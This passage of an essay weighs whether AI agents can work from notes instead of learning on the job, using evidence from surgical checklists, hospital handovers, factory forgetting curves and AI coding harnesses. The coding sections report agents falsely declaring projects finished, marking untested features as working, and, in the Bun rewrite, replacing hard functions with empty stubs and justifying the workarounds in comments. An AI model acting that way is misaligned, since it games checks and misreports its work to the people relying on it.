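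England repeated the project between 2009 and 2011 under the name Matching Michigan. Bion, Richardson and colleagues found in *‘Matching Michigan’* that infections in adult units fell from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter days to 1.48, almost exactly Michigan's final rate. But the units had joined in four successive groups, and infections were falling just as fast in the groups still waiting to start, and did not fall any faster after staff were trained. Infections that patients caught before reaching intensive care, which the program did not target, fell too. Bion and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement was probably part of a wider trend. Units also varied widely in how often they took blood samples, and a unit that takes fewer will find fewer infections.

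Researchers spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units to find out why the program had added so little. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that the government had been promoting nearly the same practices since 2007, and that staff in every unit knew and widely used them. Of the 17 units in the program, one changed radically, five built on improvements they had already begun, and 11 changed little. Only eight units understood that they were supposed to go through the checklist while inserting the line, and only two did so consistently. The others could still have low infection rates, because doctors who already followed the practices did not need a list to do so.

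Knowing the rules was not always enough. One junior doctor described inserting lines with only a pair of gloves because the senior doctor on duty did it that way and would allow nothing else. In the unit that changed most, a senior nurse watched each insertion and stepped in when anyone made a mistake, including the most senior doctors. The unit had discovered that its infection rate was far higher than anyone had thought, and the rate then fell to zero.

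So England's weak result is not good evidence that the Michigan program failed. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a later randomized trial, in other hospitals, in which the program improved on the general downward trend. The program as a whole probably works where staff are not already following the practices, but a checklist that nobody enforces may add very little.

An AI agent has an advantage here because its harness can do some of the nurse's job. A programmer can set the harness to reject any report that the work is finished if the agent hasn't run the tests. A nurse may hesitate to stop a senior doctor for fear of offending them, but a harness doesn't have this problem. However, it can enforce only steps that it can check. An agent instructed to consider what might go wrong can write a paragraph of obvious risks and carry on, much as a tired surgical team can recite the items in the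 second pause without thinking about them.

### Handing over patients at night

The handover between doctors' shifts is the nearest human equivalent to one AI session briefing the next. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* explains that the evening handover is risky because the night doctor is responsible for more patients than the day doctor, has not met most of them, and has less supervision.

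*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested a way of improving handovers between residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, at nine pediatric residency programs in the United States and Canada. The method is called I-PASS, after the five parts of a handover: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (knowing what might go wrong and planning for it), and synthesis, in which the receiving doctor shows that they have understood.

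Suppose a day doctor is handing over a four-year-old girl with asthma to a night doctor. The day doctor says that she is stable but could get worse, and summarizes why she came in and how she has responded to treatment. The day doctor then asks the night doctor to examine her at midnight and, if her breathing becomes harder, to repeat one of the medicines and call a senior colleague. Finally, the night doctor repeats the main points and asks about anything unclear.

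The handover covers what is specific to this child this evening. The night doctor already knows how to listen to a chest, how a four-year-old breathes when she is struggling, and which signs mean that the plan is no longer safe. The instruction "If her breathing becomes harder" is useful only to someone who can tell when it has. If the girl instead develops a rash, which the note doesn't cover, the night doctor has to work out whether it is a reaction to the medicine.

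After the hospitals adopted the I-PASS handover program, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, to 3.3 events per 100 admissions, according to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*. Handovers took no longer than before. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, calls I-PASS the gold standard for handovers, but The Hospitalist (2015) points out that a before-and-after comparison cannot establish that the program caused the improvement.

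I-PASS has also improved handovers without a measurable benefit to patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers of orthopedic patients. A year and a half after the switch to I-PASS, eight of the nine elements they tracked were notably better, but they found no significant difference in readmissions or several complications. Perhaps the old handovers had seldom caused those problems, or the study was too small to detect a change. Either way, a more complete note does not guarantee that the person who reads it will do better work.

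Starmer and colleagues' program changed the notes and also trained residents in handovers and communication, with senior doctors observing them. The share of residents who reported having had such training rose from 60.3% to 98.9%, according to *I-PASS reduces medical errors during patient handoffs*. Some of the fall in errors may therefore come from skills the residents learned. A defender of notes can accept this, because a company could train a model to write and read handovers before releasing it, as *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes, and then keep its weights fixed.

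An AI agent could copy the last step of I-PASS by having the new session repeat the note back to the old one and ask what is missing. To allow this, the harness would usually have to reopen the old session from its transcript. This would use more compute than passing on a written note alone, but it should catch some of the gaps the note leaves.

A hospital also has continuity that a chain of AI sessions lacks. The day doctor returns in the morning and remembers the girl, so the note has to cover only about twelve hours. The night doctor remembers her too, and has learned a little more about asthma by looking after her. On a long project, the fiftieth AI session may depend on a note from the forty-ninth, which depended on a note from the forty-eighth. If one session omits a detail that seemed unimportant, later sessions will lack it unless one has a reason to search a stored transcript and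 finds it there.

### Whether pretraining is medical school

A checklist would be almost useless to people without medical training. Visitors from the waiting room could use the WHO list to ask the patient's name and count the sponges. They could read out the item about the patient's airway, but they wouldn't know what to look for, and they couldn't perform the operation. None of the hospital studies tested whether documents could replace training, because everyone in them was already a professional or close to becoming one.

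Surgical checklists and hospital handovers do support the use of notes by a model that is already competent at the job. Such a model may still fail to follow an instruction halfway through a long task, or mark the task as finished when one file is missing. It also starts each session with no information about the previous day's work, like a night doctor meeting the patients for the first time. Checklists and handovers address both problems, and the surgical evidence suggests that even excellent workers benefit from them.

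Defenders of notes can reply that pretraining already gives a model the equivalent of medical school. In this first and largest stage of training, the model learns from an enormous amount of text, including far more textbooks than any student reads. If that teaches it the profession, it needs only the local rules and a briefing on the current patients, as a newly hired doctor does. This is close to Dario Amodei's position. It is a strong reply for work that the training covers well, because a model that relies on notes may still be skilled at that work, just as a surgeon who uses a checklist can still operate.

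Medical school graduates, however, become surgeons by operating under supervision for years as residents. AI companies do something similar after pretraining, when they have models attempt many tasks and adjust the weights according to the results. A model may therefore have had something like a residency in programming before its first customer uses it. But this training covers only the tasks the company chose, which leaves out any job the company did not think of or could not imitate, such as editing Dwarkesh Patel's interviews to his taste.

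Doctors also continue to learn after they qualify. A surgeon who trained before keyhole surgery became common had to learn to work with long instruments while watching a screen, and a checklist for the new operation would not have been enough. If a model's job changed as much, the model might manage from a description, because it can combine much of what it learned in training. If it couldn't, the company would have to train a new version, and might never include that skill.

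An employer can get some idea of which problem a model has by giving it the same task several times. If the model does a step well nine times and leaves it out the tenth, it can do the step, and a checklist should help. If it fails every time, it may lack a fact, such as which database the tests need, and a sentence in its notes may be enough. The difficult case is a model that has all the facts, follows every item on the list, and still produces work that an experienced person would reject. More items are unlikely to help it much, just as a longer checklist would not have taught the visitors from the waiting room to operate.

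## Factories and shops that kept or lost what they had learned

A hospital may lose every surgeon over thirty years and still be good. Surgeons leave at different times, so those who stay can teach those who arrive, although defenders of notes count this in their favor because the hospital must keep what it knows somewhere other than in the people who left. To find out how much a workplace keeps without its people, researchers have measured how costs changed at factories and shops that cut production, lost many of their staff or opened a second shift.

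### Routines

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared a firm's routines to a person's skills in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the usual starting point on this subject. A routine is a regular way of doing things that an organization keeps even as its members change. Nobody needs to have designed it or to understand all of it, as long as each person does their part when someone else's work requires it.

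Suppose a customer returns a table with a cracked leg to a furniture company. A written policy allows returns within 30 days, and the company's software requires a manager's code for a large refund. One clerk can tell from the crack whether the carrier or the factory was at fault. She also knows that the carrier pays quickly if she telephones but ignores claims made through its online form. Everyone else knows to ask her. So the company keeps what it knows about returns in a document, a tool, the clerk's head, and her colleagues' knowledge of whom to ask. If she is away for a week, the policy and the software still work, but a new colleague who has never heard of her will use the online form and get no reply.

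Nelson and Winter wrote that organizations "remember a routine largely by exercising it", much as people keep up their skills by using them (quoted in Benkard's 2000 study of aircraft production, *Learning and Forgetting*). They gave more weight to practice than the argument for notes does, which relies on procedures and records to carry a firm's knowledge to whoever comes next. If they are right, a factory that closes for a year and reopens with all its files intact should be worse at its work than before.

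### Experience that fades

Manufacturers have long known that the work gets cheaper with practice. In 1936 T. P. Wright showed that the labor needed to build an aircraft falls as its maker builds more of them, and engineers came to expect a fall of about 20% each time the total doubled. The relationship is

*c* = *aK*^(−*b*)

where *c* is the cost of making one unit, in money or hours of labor, and *K* is the stock of experience, counted in units made. The constant *a* is the cost when *K* is 1, and *b* sets how fast the cost falls as experience grows. If *b* is 0.32, doubling *K* multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), or 0.80, which is the engineers' 20%.

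In the original version, *K* counts every unit the factory has ever made, so experience can only grow. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple allowed it to fade in a 1990 study of wartime shipyards:

*K*_t = *λK*_(t−1) + *q*_(t−1)

Here *K*_t is the stock of experience in month *t*, *K*_(t−1) is the stock a month earlier, and *q*_(t−1) is the number of units the factory made in that earlier month. *λ* (lambda) is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If *λ* is 1, the factory loses no experience and the formula is the same as the old one.

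Suppose *λ* is 0.9 and the factory makes nothing for a year. It keeps 90% of its remaining experience each month, so after twelve months it has 0.9^12, or 28%, left. If *b* is 0.32, the first unit after the break costs about 1.5 times as much as the last one before it.

A factory that never stops also reaches a limit. Its experience levels off when each month's output only replaces what fades that month. This happens at *q* ÷ (1 − *λ*), or ten months' output if *λ* is 0.9.

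The formula does not show where the experience was stored. Benkard suggests that it might fade because people leave, those who stay get rusty, and unused routines lapse. But written records don't lose a tenth of their contents every month. If *λ* is well below 1 in a factory that kept its records, either much of the experience was never in them or people had stopped using them properly.

### Ships, airliners and pizza

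Argote and her colleagues studied the American yards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, during the Second World War. They found that experience faded quickly. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a newsletter article, quotes the researcher César Hidalgo, who puts their estimate of the loss at 15% to 25% a month. At those rates, a yard that stood idle for a year would keep 3% to 14% of what it had learned.

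That estimate has not held up well. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) went back to records in the National Archives, allowed for changes in what the yards were building, and found much lower rates of forgetting that "may well be zero". Hidalgo reads Thompson's figures as 3% to 6% a month, which would leave the yards with between 69% and 48% of what they had learned after a year.

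Thompson had already questioned how much the shipbuilders learned in the first place. Output per worker rose impressively at Calship, one of the largest yards, but his earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, ties the rise closely to more equipment per worker and to falling quality, which he measured by the chance that a ship would develop serious fractures. Some of the apparent learning therefore came from added machinery and hasty work, so the Liberty ships are probably weak evidence for critics of notes.

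Lockheed's L-1011, a wide-body airliner, is better suited to the question because its production rose and fell so widely. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at rates between 4 and 42 a year, and gave Benkard figures for the labor that went into them. Over the first 112 planes, the hours per plane fell much as the old curve predicts. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak at plane 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980.

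Benkard argues that Lockheed lost experience when orders fell sharply. Aircraft makers lay people off in a slump and often cannot rehire them. Lockheed's union contract made this worse. Senior workers could claim a better job when one opened, and could take a junior colleague's job during layoffs. A single opening could move as many as ten people into work they had to be trained for. Individual workers may also have forgotten things, since one assembly could take up to four weeks and a worker might not repeat a given task for a long time.

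A curve that allowed experience to fade explained more than three-quarters of the variation that the old curve had left unexplained. Benkard estimated that *λ*, the share of experience kept from one month to the next, was 0.96, which leaves 61% after a year without production. At that rate, a plant that steadily built 20 planes a year would never have more than about 42 planes' worth of experience.

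Experience also carried over only partly from one version of the plane to another. In 1978 Lockheed introduced the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, and built it in the same plants. Only about 70% of the experience with the older versions counted toward the new one. Benkard estimated that the first L-1011-500 took about 25% more labor than another plane of the older type would have.

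Lockheed presumably kept its drawings and work instructions through all of this. If Benkard is right, they were not enough to let newly hired or reassigned workers build a plane as fast as the people before them. He thinks most of the learning in aircraft and shipbuilding comes from workers getting better through repetition. In chemical plants and chip factories, engineers keep making small changes to the process, and a new temperature setting is much easier to write down than what makes a riveter fast.

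Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, reports that three other economists, Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, doubt that Lockheed forgot so much. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked in the 1980s for McDonnell Douglas, whose DC-10 competed with the L-1011, and they knew that many other problems can disrupt an assembly line. Parts may arrive late, or an airline with a grounded plane may insist that the manufacturer take a part out of an unfinished one. Once the three included shortages, strikes and grounded planes in their model, it matched the costs of another airliner, the MD-80, very closely without assuming any forgetting. For the L-1011 they had no figures on parts shortages and used a substitute, but forgetting still seemed to matter much less.

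They also looked at strikes, when supervisors and managers took over work on the line. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. I would not expect a much larger effect even using Benkard's figures.

If experience fades at his rate, a three-month stop would leave 88% of it and raise the hours by about 8%, and strikers return to their old jobs afterwards. The parts shortages are a more serious objection. They tend to happen when a factory is rushing to meet new orders, which is also when it has the most inexperienced workers, so shortages and lost experience would cause trouble at the same time. Lockheed probably did lose experience, but perhaps much less than 39% a year.

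Forgetting also happens in much simpler work. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza shops in southwestern Pennsylvania week by week for a year and a half. The cost of making a pizza fell as a shop gained experience, but what the shop had learned faded rapidly. This knowledge also passed between shops with the same owner. All 36 shops belonged to one chain and presumably had the same manual, so those with the same owner seem to have had another way of sharing what they learned, such as visits, telephone calls or a manager who moved between shops.

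In most of these studies, nobody can tell whether the knowledge left with departing workers or faded in those who stayed. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) separated the two causes using data on ambulance companies and their staff, and found that fading individual skills accounted for a sizable part of the loss. A model with fixed weights has an advantage here because it doesn't get worse with disuse, whereas a paramedic who hasn't treated a rare injury for two years may be slower at it.

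In the formula, *λ* is 1 for a model's notes as long as somebody keeps the files and they remain true, and 0 for anything the model learned in a session but did not write down. For people, *λ* is somewhere in between in both cases. Whether the model's arrangement is better depends on how much of the experience gets into the notes.

### A second shift and a chain of stores

Comparing a factory's first shift with a second one added later is a more direct way to find out where its knowledge is. The evening workers are new, but they use the same building, machines and procedures as the day workers. If they are soon about as productive as the day shift has become, most of what the plant learned must be in things the two shifts share. If they have to repeat the day shift's slow start, most of it was in the day workers' heads. *Organizational Learning Curves* (Epple, Argote and Devadas, 1991) sets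 out a method for measuring how knowledge moves within a plant.

*An Empirical Investigation of the Microstructure of Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer* (Epple, Argote and Murphy, 1996) examines a truck plant that added a second shift. The new shift acquired much of what the first had learned. This is some of the best evidence that an organization can pass on what it has learned to people who did not have the original experience.

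Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion about a car plant with hundreds of separate processes along its line. Workers were important in the learning, but most of the knowledge did not stay with them. The researchers connect this with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. In such a system, a worker might report that a door seal keeps slipping, and an engineer might alter the clamp that holds it. Everyone who uses the clamp would then fit the seal properly, including people who never heard about the problem.

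The altered clamp supports the defenders of notes better than a written warning about door seals would, because it works even if nobody reads a warning. An AI agent can do something similar. If it finds that a supplier's invoices put the day before the month, it can write a short program that converts the dates, and every later session can run the program without rediscovering the problem. This improves the workplace without changing the agent's weights. How much it helps depends on how much of the job can be turned into tools, and nobody has built a tool that picks the right length for an interview clip.

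The shift studies leave some doubt about how much the documents contributed. Besides manuals, two shifts share machines, a floor plan and usually some managers, and day workers can show evening workers what to do at the changeover. The evening workers also learn on the job from their first day, which may explain part of their quick start. A new AI session can have the manuals and the machines, but it won't get better at the work over the following month unless someone improves the notes or the tools.

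Shops offer evidence about written procedures. *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) used 48 months of records from the American stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores that lost more employees had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The harm was pronounced where managers tolerated deviations from the standard procedures, but higher turnover did no harm where managers insisted that employees follow them.

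This is encouraging for AI, because an agent that starts every session from scratch is like a shop that replaces its whole staff overnight. All the stores belonged to the same chain, so the difference probably depended more on whether anyone enforced the procedures than on their content, as with the surgical checklist. A harness can enforce some procedures very strictly.

The comparison has limits. Managers who are strict about procedures may also be better at hiring and training, which would protect their stores in other ways. The stores also lost only some employees at a time, so the rest could show newcomers where things were. Ton and Huckman confine their advice to work that depends on repeating known tasks. Stocking shelves and taking returns are largely of this kind, as is a lot of office work, but finding out why a new product isn't selling is not.

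Even for standardized work, procedures may protect an organization from turnover only up to a point. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) compares 30 divisions of a single agency. Where strict rules governed the task, performance improved as turnover rose at first, then got worse at higher levels. Some departures may be healthy, since new people bring energy and the worst performers may be the ones who leave, but too many seem to do damage that the rules cannot prevent.

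An organization can also write down the right lesson and ignore it. In *Design, Decide, Forget*, Jones describes how the US Navy, after more than two centuries of building ships, still makes avoidable mistakes, such as starting construction before the design is finished. In March 2025 Ronald O'Rourke, a naval analyst at the Congressional Research Service, urged Congress to have the Navy set up a permanent body to collect and pass on lessons from shipbuilding, as he had been recommending for over a decade. Such a body might well help with technical details, but "finish the design first" is a simple lesson that people in the Navy have very probably heard already. Jones also describes how accountability weakens once a program has enough political and industrial support. An AI agent has no such interest in keeping a program going, but the people instructing it may.

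### Companies that do not know how they work

A firm can preserve what it knows in written procedures only if somebody there knows it well enough to write it down. The sociologist Ruthanne Huising studied teams of employees whose companies had asked them to map how the work was really done, from raw materials to finished goods. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School described her findings in 2025 in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. The teams found processes whose results nobody used, several groups doing the same work, and semi-official ways of getting things done. After a manager took him through the map, one chief executive called the company "even more fucked up than I imagined." Many of the employees had been rising stars, and they became disillusioned.

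His company had still been making and selling its products. This fits Nelson and Winter's account, in which a routine can work without anyone having an overall picture of it. But it counts against the argument for notes. The chief executive was badly wrong, and a model that had read every official procedure at the company would have known roughly as much as he did.

Much of what the official documents leave out is tacit knowledge that people could share but haven't. The furniture company's policy doesn't mention that the carrier ignores its own online form, because whoever wrote the policy had never tried to use the form. A new employee learns this within a month, either by waiting for a payment that never comes or by complaining about it at lunch.

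Huising's study also offers some support for relying on notes. Once a few employees had the time and authority to trace the work, they were able to map a great deal of it on paper. An AI could presumably do much of this more cheaply. Maps go out of date, and a company would need to keep paying for new ones, but that is a smaller objection if an AI makes them.

Mollick considers a different reply, that AI may not need to understand the process at all. He takes this idea from Richard Sutton's essay on the "bitter lesson" of AI research. Programmers spent decades putting human knowledge of chess into software, and then in 2017 AlphaZero surpassed that software by playing against itself, with no knowledge beyond the rules. Mollick suggests that companies might likewise define what a good sales report looks like and train AI to produce one, instead of trying to untangle their processes. He asked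 two agents for the same chart. The makers of Manus had written hundreds of lines of instructions for it, including how to draw up a to-do list, while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent on the quality of its results. Both produced the chart, but ChatGPT agent found better sources, and its spreadsheet worked while Manus's had errors.

He leaves open whether companies are enough like chess for this to work. One reader objected that a nonprofit's aims, such as trust and participation, are hard to score and often conflict. Another pointed out that a step that looks useless may exist for a good reason nobody has written down. For instance, if the furniture company judged an AI by how fast it closed returns, the AI might stop phoning the carrier, and the losses would show up months later in someone else's budget.

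Even if Mollick's suggestion works, it does not help the argument for notes, because training on results changes a model's weights. A company that trained a model on thousands of its own sales reports would be teaching it the job in the way the argument says is unnecessary. Mollick also expected Manus, whose makers had relied more heavily on written instructions, to improve more slowly than the other of his two agents.

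### Reading every message

Defenders of notes have a better answer, which is to give the model more than the official documents. Huising's teams were a few people with limited time, but a model could read every email, chat message, support ticket and log the company has kept. It could see that a weekly report goes to forty people and that none of them has opened it since March. It could work out who knows what by noticing whose replies end a discussion. If the clerk at the furniture company has ever written to a colleague, "Don't bother with the form, just ring them," the model could find that too.

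At a company that does most of its work in writing, this may recover most of what the official procedures leave out. It would probably do better than the average new employee, who reads only part of the manual and is embarrassed to keep asking questions.

The volume of messages is a problem, though perhaps a temporary one. If each of 200 employees writes 40 messages a day, at 100 tokens each, the company produces 800,000 tokens a day, which nearly fills a context window of a million tokens, so the model has to search the records or work from summaries. Searching works well when it is clear what to look for. But when the model is about to fill in the carrier's form, nothing in particular prompts a search for evidence that the form is useless, unless the model discovered this in an earlier session and left a note where it would be seen.

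A harder problem is that people write messages when something has gone wrong or they need an answer, and seldom to record that they did the usual thing. A clerk telephones the carrier every Tuesday, and the only trace is a payment that arrives on Thursday. People also deliberately keep some things out of writing, such as which manager will approve a late expense claim if asked nicely. Factories and building sites record even less of what their workers do, and Lockheed's mail would not have taught a new worker to rivet as fast as an experienced one.

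The model can fill some of these gaps by asking questions, as Amodei proposed an AI editor should do with Patel and his staff. It could interview the clerk for an hour and would probably learn about the telephone call. This works best while she is still there and willing to talk, and she may be less willing if she expects the model to take her job. The interview also records only what she knows that day. If the carrier changed its claims department next spring, she would notice the change from the tone of the first call. After she has gone, the model has to notice that the payments have stopped, find out why, and correct the note.

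## AI coding agents that work from notes

AI agents seem to have got further with notes in software than in any other work. Most of what a programmer does ends up in a file, whereas a clerk's telephone calls leave almost no record. Some agents now spend days on programs far too large for a context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, from November 2025, compares such a job to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

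### One program over many sessions

In an example from a talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026), a user asks an agent to build a copy of the workplace chat program Slack. In Anthropic's design, the first session sets up the project without building any features. It writes a script that gets the program running, starts a progress log, and turns the request into a list of more than 200 features. It also saves a first version in Git, a tool that keeps every version of a project with a short message about each change.

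Every later session follows the same steps, according to the summary of the article on the website *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*. The agent reads the progress log and the Git messages, chooses one feature, builds it, and tests it in a web browser as a user would. It then saves the new version and marks the feature as working.

If the fortieth session has to add a search box, the agent's context window holds nothing about earlier sessions' work on storing messages, but the agent can read and run the code that stores them. It can use Git to find out when a strange-looking line appeared or to undo a bad change. If the search box stops people from sending messages, a test of sending fails, and the agent finds out even if no earlier session left a warning. Khan and Lipizzi's agents seldom looked things up in their notes, but a test avoids that problem as long as the harness runs it.

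The harness includes the list of features because agents did badly without one. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary with the same title as the article, describes three ways they failed. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code with no explanation. Agents in later sessions saw how much already existed and declared the whole project finished. Agents also ticked off features without checking that they worked from start to finish. The harness lets an agent change only the mark that shows whether a feature works, so the agent can't make the job easier by deleting a hard feature.

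### What a summary leaves out

When work outgrows a session's context window, it can continue through compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary within the same session, or through a reset, which starts a fresh session from a written handover. In a follow-up article, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be the limit of its window. Compaction did not prevent this, so the harness used resets. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not stop early, and the engineer who wrote the article removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into stages of one feature each.

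So some of this elaborate note-keeping made up for weaknesses that better training later removed. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says more generally that a harness is built on assumptions about what a model can't do, and that those assumptions go out of date. This fits the hope in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that users can wait for the next release, though only for general ability at long jobs.

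Summaries can also drop the reason for a decision, which is why Claude Code often undid the optimizations (changes that make a program run better) that Patel mentioned in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay. Fast code is often odder than the simple code it replaced, and an agent that doesn't know why may tidy it up. A comment beside the code would probably have prevented this, and a speed test would have caught it, but someone had to write the comment or the test while the reason was still in the agent's context window.

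As Anthropic puts it, an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. The company's "dreaming" feature, announced in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), postpones part of that decision. A scheduled process reviews past sessions and stored notes, looks for patterns, and reorganizes the notes. If the same mistake occurred in three sessions, the process can detect the repetition, which would not be visible within any one session. It may also recover a reason that appears in the transcripts, but it can't recover one that the user never typed.

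### Whether reading the code replaces six months on the job

Amodei relies heavily on programming when he argues that models can manage without learning on the job. He told Patel in February 2026 that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code. He also said that Claude Code's unfamiliarity with a customer's codebase (all the code of a project) and its lack of a year's experience at the company are not high on the list of complaints he hears.

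Patel thought programming was a special case, because a codebase is an external memory and he did not know how many other jobs have one. Amodei took Patel to be conceding that a model can read everything an engineer spends months learning about a codebase.

Amodei's reply is convincing about programming, but it doesn't resolve Patel's doubt about other jobs. Patel did not press him on this. He asked instead whether AI was really making programmers more productive, and cited a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei answered that the benefit was unmistakable inside Anthropic. He estimated the overall speed-up at 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

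Neither figure isolates the value of knowing a codebase, and models have improved a lot since. But the developers in the study were working on projects they already knew, which may matter. The AI had to gain that familiarity by reading, so these developers were the people it was least likely to help.

### A theory that the text does not contain

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur would have rejected Amodei's account. In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, he argued that programmers mainly produce a theory, in their own heads, of how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with. Someone who has the theory can explain why each part of the program is as it is, and can fit in a new request neatly because they see how it resembles something the program already does. Naur held that code and documentation can't contain the whole theory.

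His best example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written it and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group had the code, full documentation and the first group's advice, but it still proposed additions that made no use of what the design already offered. The first group could see at once how to do the same things simply. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without the first group's help, piecemeal additions had made the original structure useless.

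Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, and that newcomers can't properly revive it from documents. He preferred that they write a new one. His few examples come from his own experience, but they resemble Collins's laser laboratories, even though a program, unlike a laser, is itself text.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, in a programming language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's code into another language, Rust, in 11 days in May. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been making Bun crash.

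Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The computing cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in presenting the work favorably. But the result is in public use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) examined his copy of Claude Code and reports convincing signs that it runs on the new Bun.

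The work began with notes. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. Agents then went through every file to work out how long the program needed each piece of data, and recorded the answers in a table. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated the 1,448 files, while others looked for mistakes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says this stage took about two days.

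None of the new code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up and fixed. Then they ran Bun's own tests and fixed whatever failed. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first full run on the project's test servers.

Together, the sessions rebuilt Bun, though none remembered working on it. This is weaker evidence against Naur than it seems, because the old code and the tests supplied nearly everything that a translation needs. The Zig code determined what Bun should do in every situation, including ones that nobody had thought about. The tests contained more than a million checks, and because they were written in a third language, TypeScript, they ran on the new version as they had on the old. An agent could therefore correct many mistakes without understanding Bun as a whole.

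The port also didn't change Bun's design. Sumner chose a mechanical translation, and says that anyone who understands the old code will understand the new. So he and his team kept whatever theory of Bun they already had. He also had experience with this kind of work, because Bun began as a line-by-line translation of another tool, and that experience persuaded him to convert everything at once.

One part of the port does count against Naur. The Zig code did not state how long each piece of data had to last, and the team had managed this partly through what Sumner calls "really close attention". The agents worked out much of it by tracing the code, so a patient reader could recover from the text much of what programmers had been carrying in their heads.

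Sumner counts 19 faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. One involved a note that nobody acted on. The port set a storage limit using a temporary value of 64, with a comment that a later phase would put in the right one. The comment was accurate and in the obvious place, but the temporary value was still there when users' projects began to hit the limit.

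Sumner, meanwhile, was learning on the job. Early on, copies of Claude disrupted each other's work with certain Git commands, so he had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. Later he asked for code that would compile, and the agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones and wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. He added a rule that if a workaround needed a paragraph to justify it, the code was wrong, and within a few hours the behavior had stopped. That is an impressive result for one sentence, but it came from a person who had watched the agents for days and could recognize a bad excuse.

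Nobody has had time to run a harder test of Naur's claim, which would be to have agents extend Bun for five years without Sumner's team and then check whether the design still made sense.

### Instruction files

One successful project can't show how much written guidance usually helps. More than 60,000 public software projects now include a file such as AGENTS.md, which typically gives agents an overview of the code and instructions about tools and tests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured whether these files help.

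They gave four coding agents 300 tasks from well-known projects that had no such file, and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had provided one. The agents tried every task both without a file and with one written by a model. They also tried the 138 tasks with the developers' own files. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed a set of tests.

Files written by models lowered the success rate by half a point on the well-known projects and by two points on the others. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the models'. The model-written files also raised costs by 20% or more, because agents did more testing and exploring.

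The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and they almost never used it when the file didn't mention it. But the overviews did not help them find the relevant code any sooner, probably because they could learn the same things by looking around the project. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation, model-written files raised the success rate by 2.7 points. These results are better evidence for Amodei's claim about codebases than for the usefulness of notes, since the agents seem to have got most of what they needed from the project itself.

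The tests can't measure everything people want from these files. A developer may use a file to ask for a certain style, and code in the wrong style can still pass. In addition, all the projects were in Python, which models handle very well.

Newer models gave a similar result. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 17. Claude passed 53.3% of its attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. Letting the agents look up separate topic files did no better. With so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

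Khatri's inspection of the near misses is more useful. One task required the program to renew a login before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after the login had failed. This was a poor design choice, not a missing fact about the project, and Khatri traces the other near misses he describes to similar failures of skill. These cases don't fit either side of the dispute well. A better project file would not have helped, and six months on the project might not have helped either, because the agent lacked general engineering skill, which a model could get from ordinary training before release.

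On one project, the file included a useful warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full set less often, and its average time fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066. The averages cover only five tasks, but one would expect a good note to save time this way.

### Skills written by people and by models

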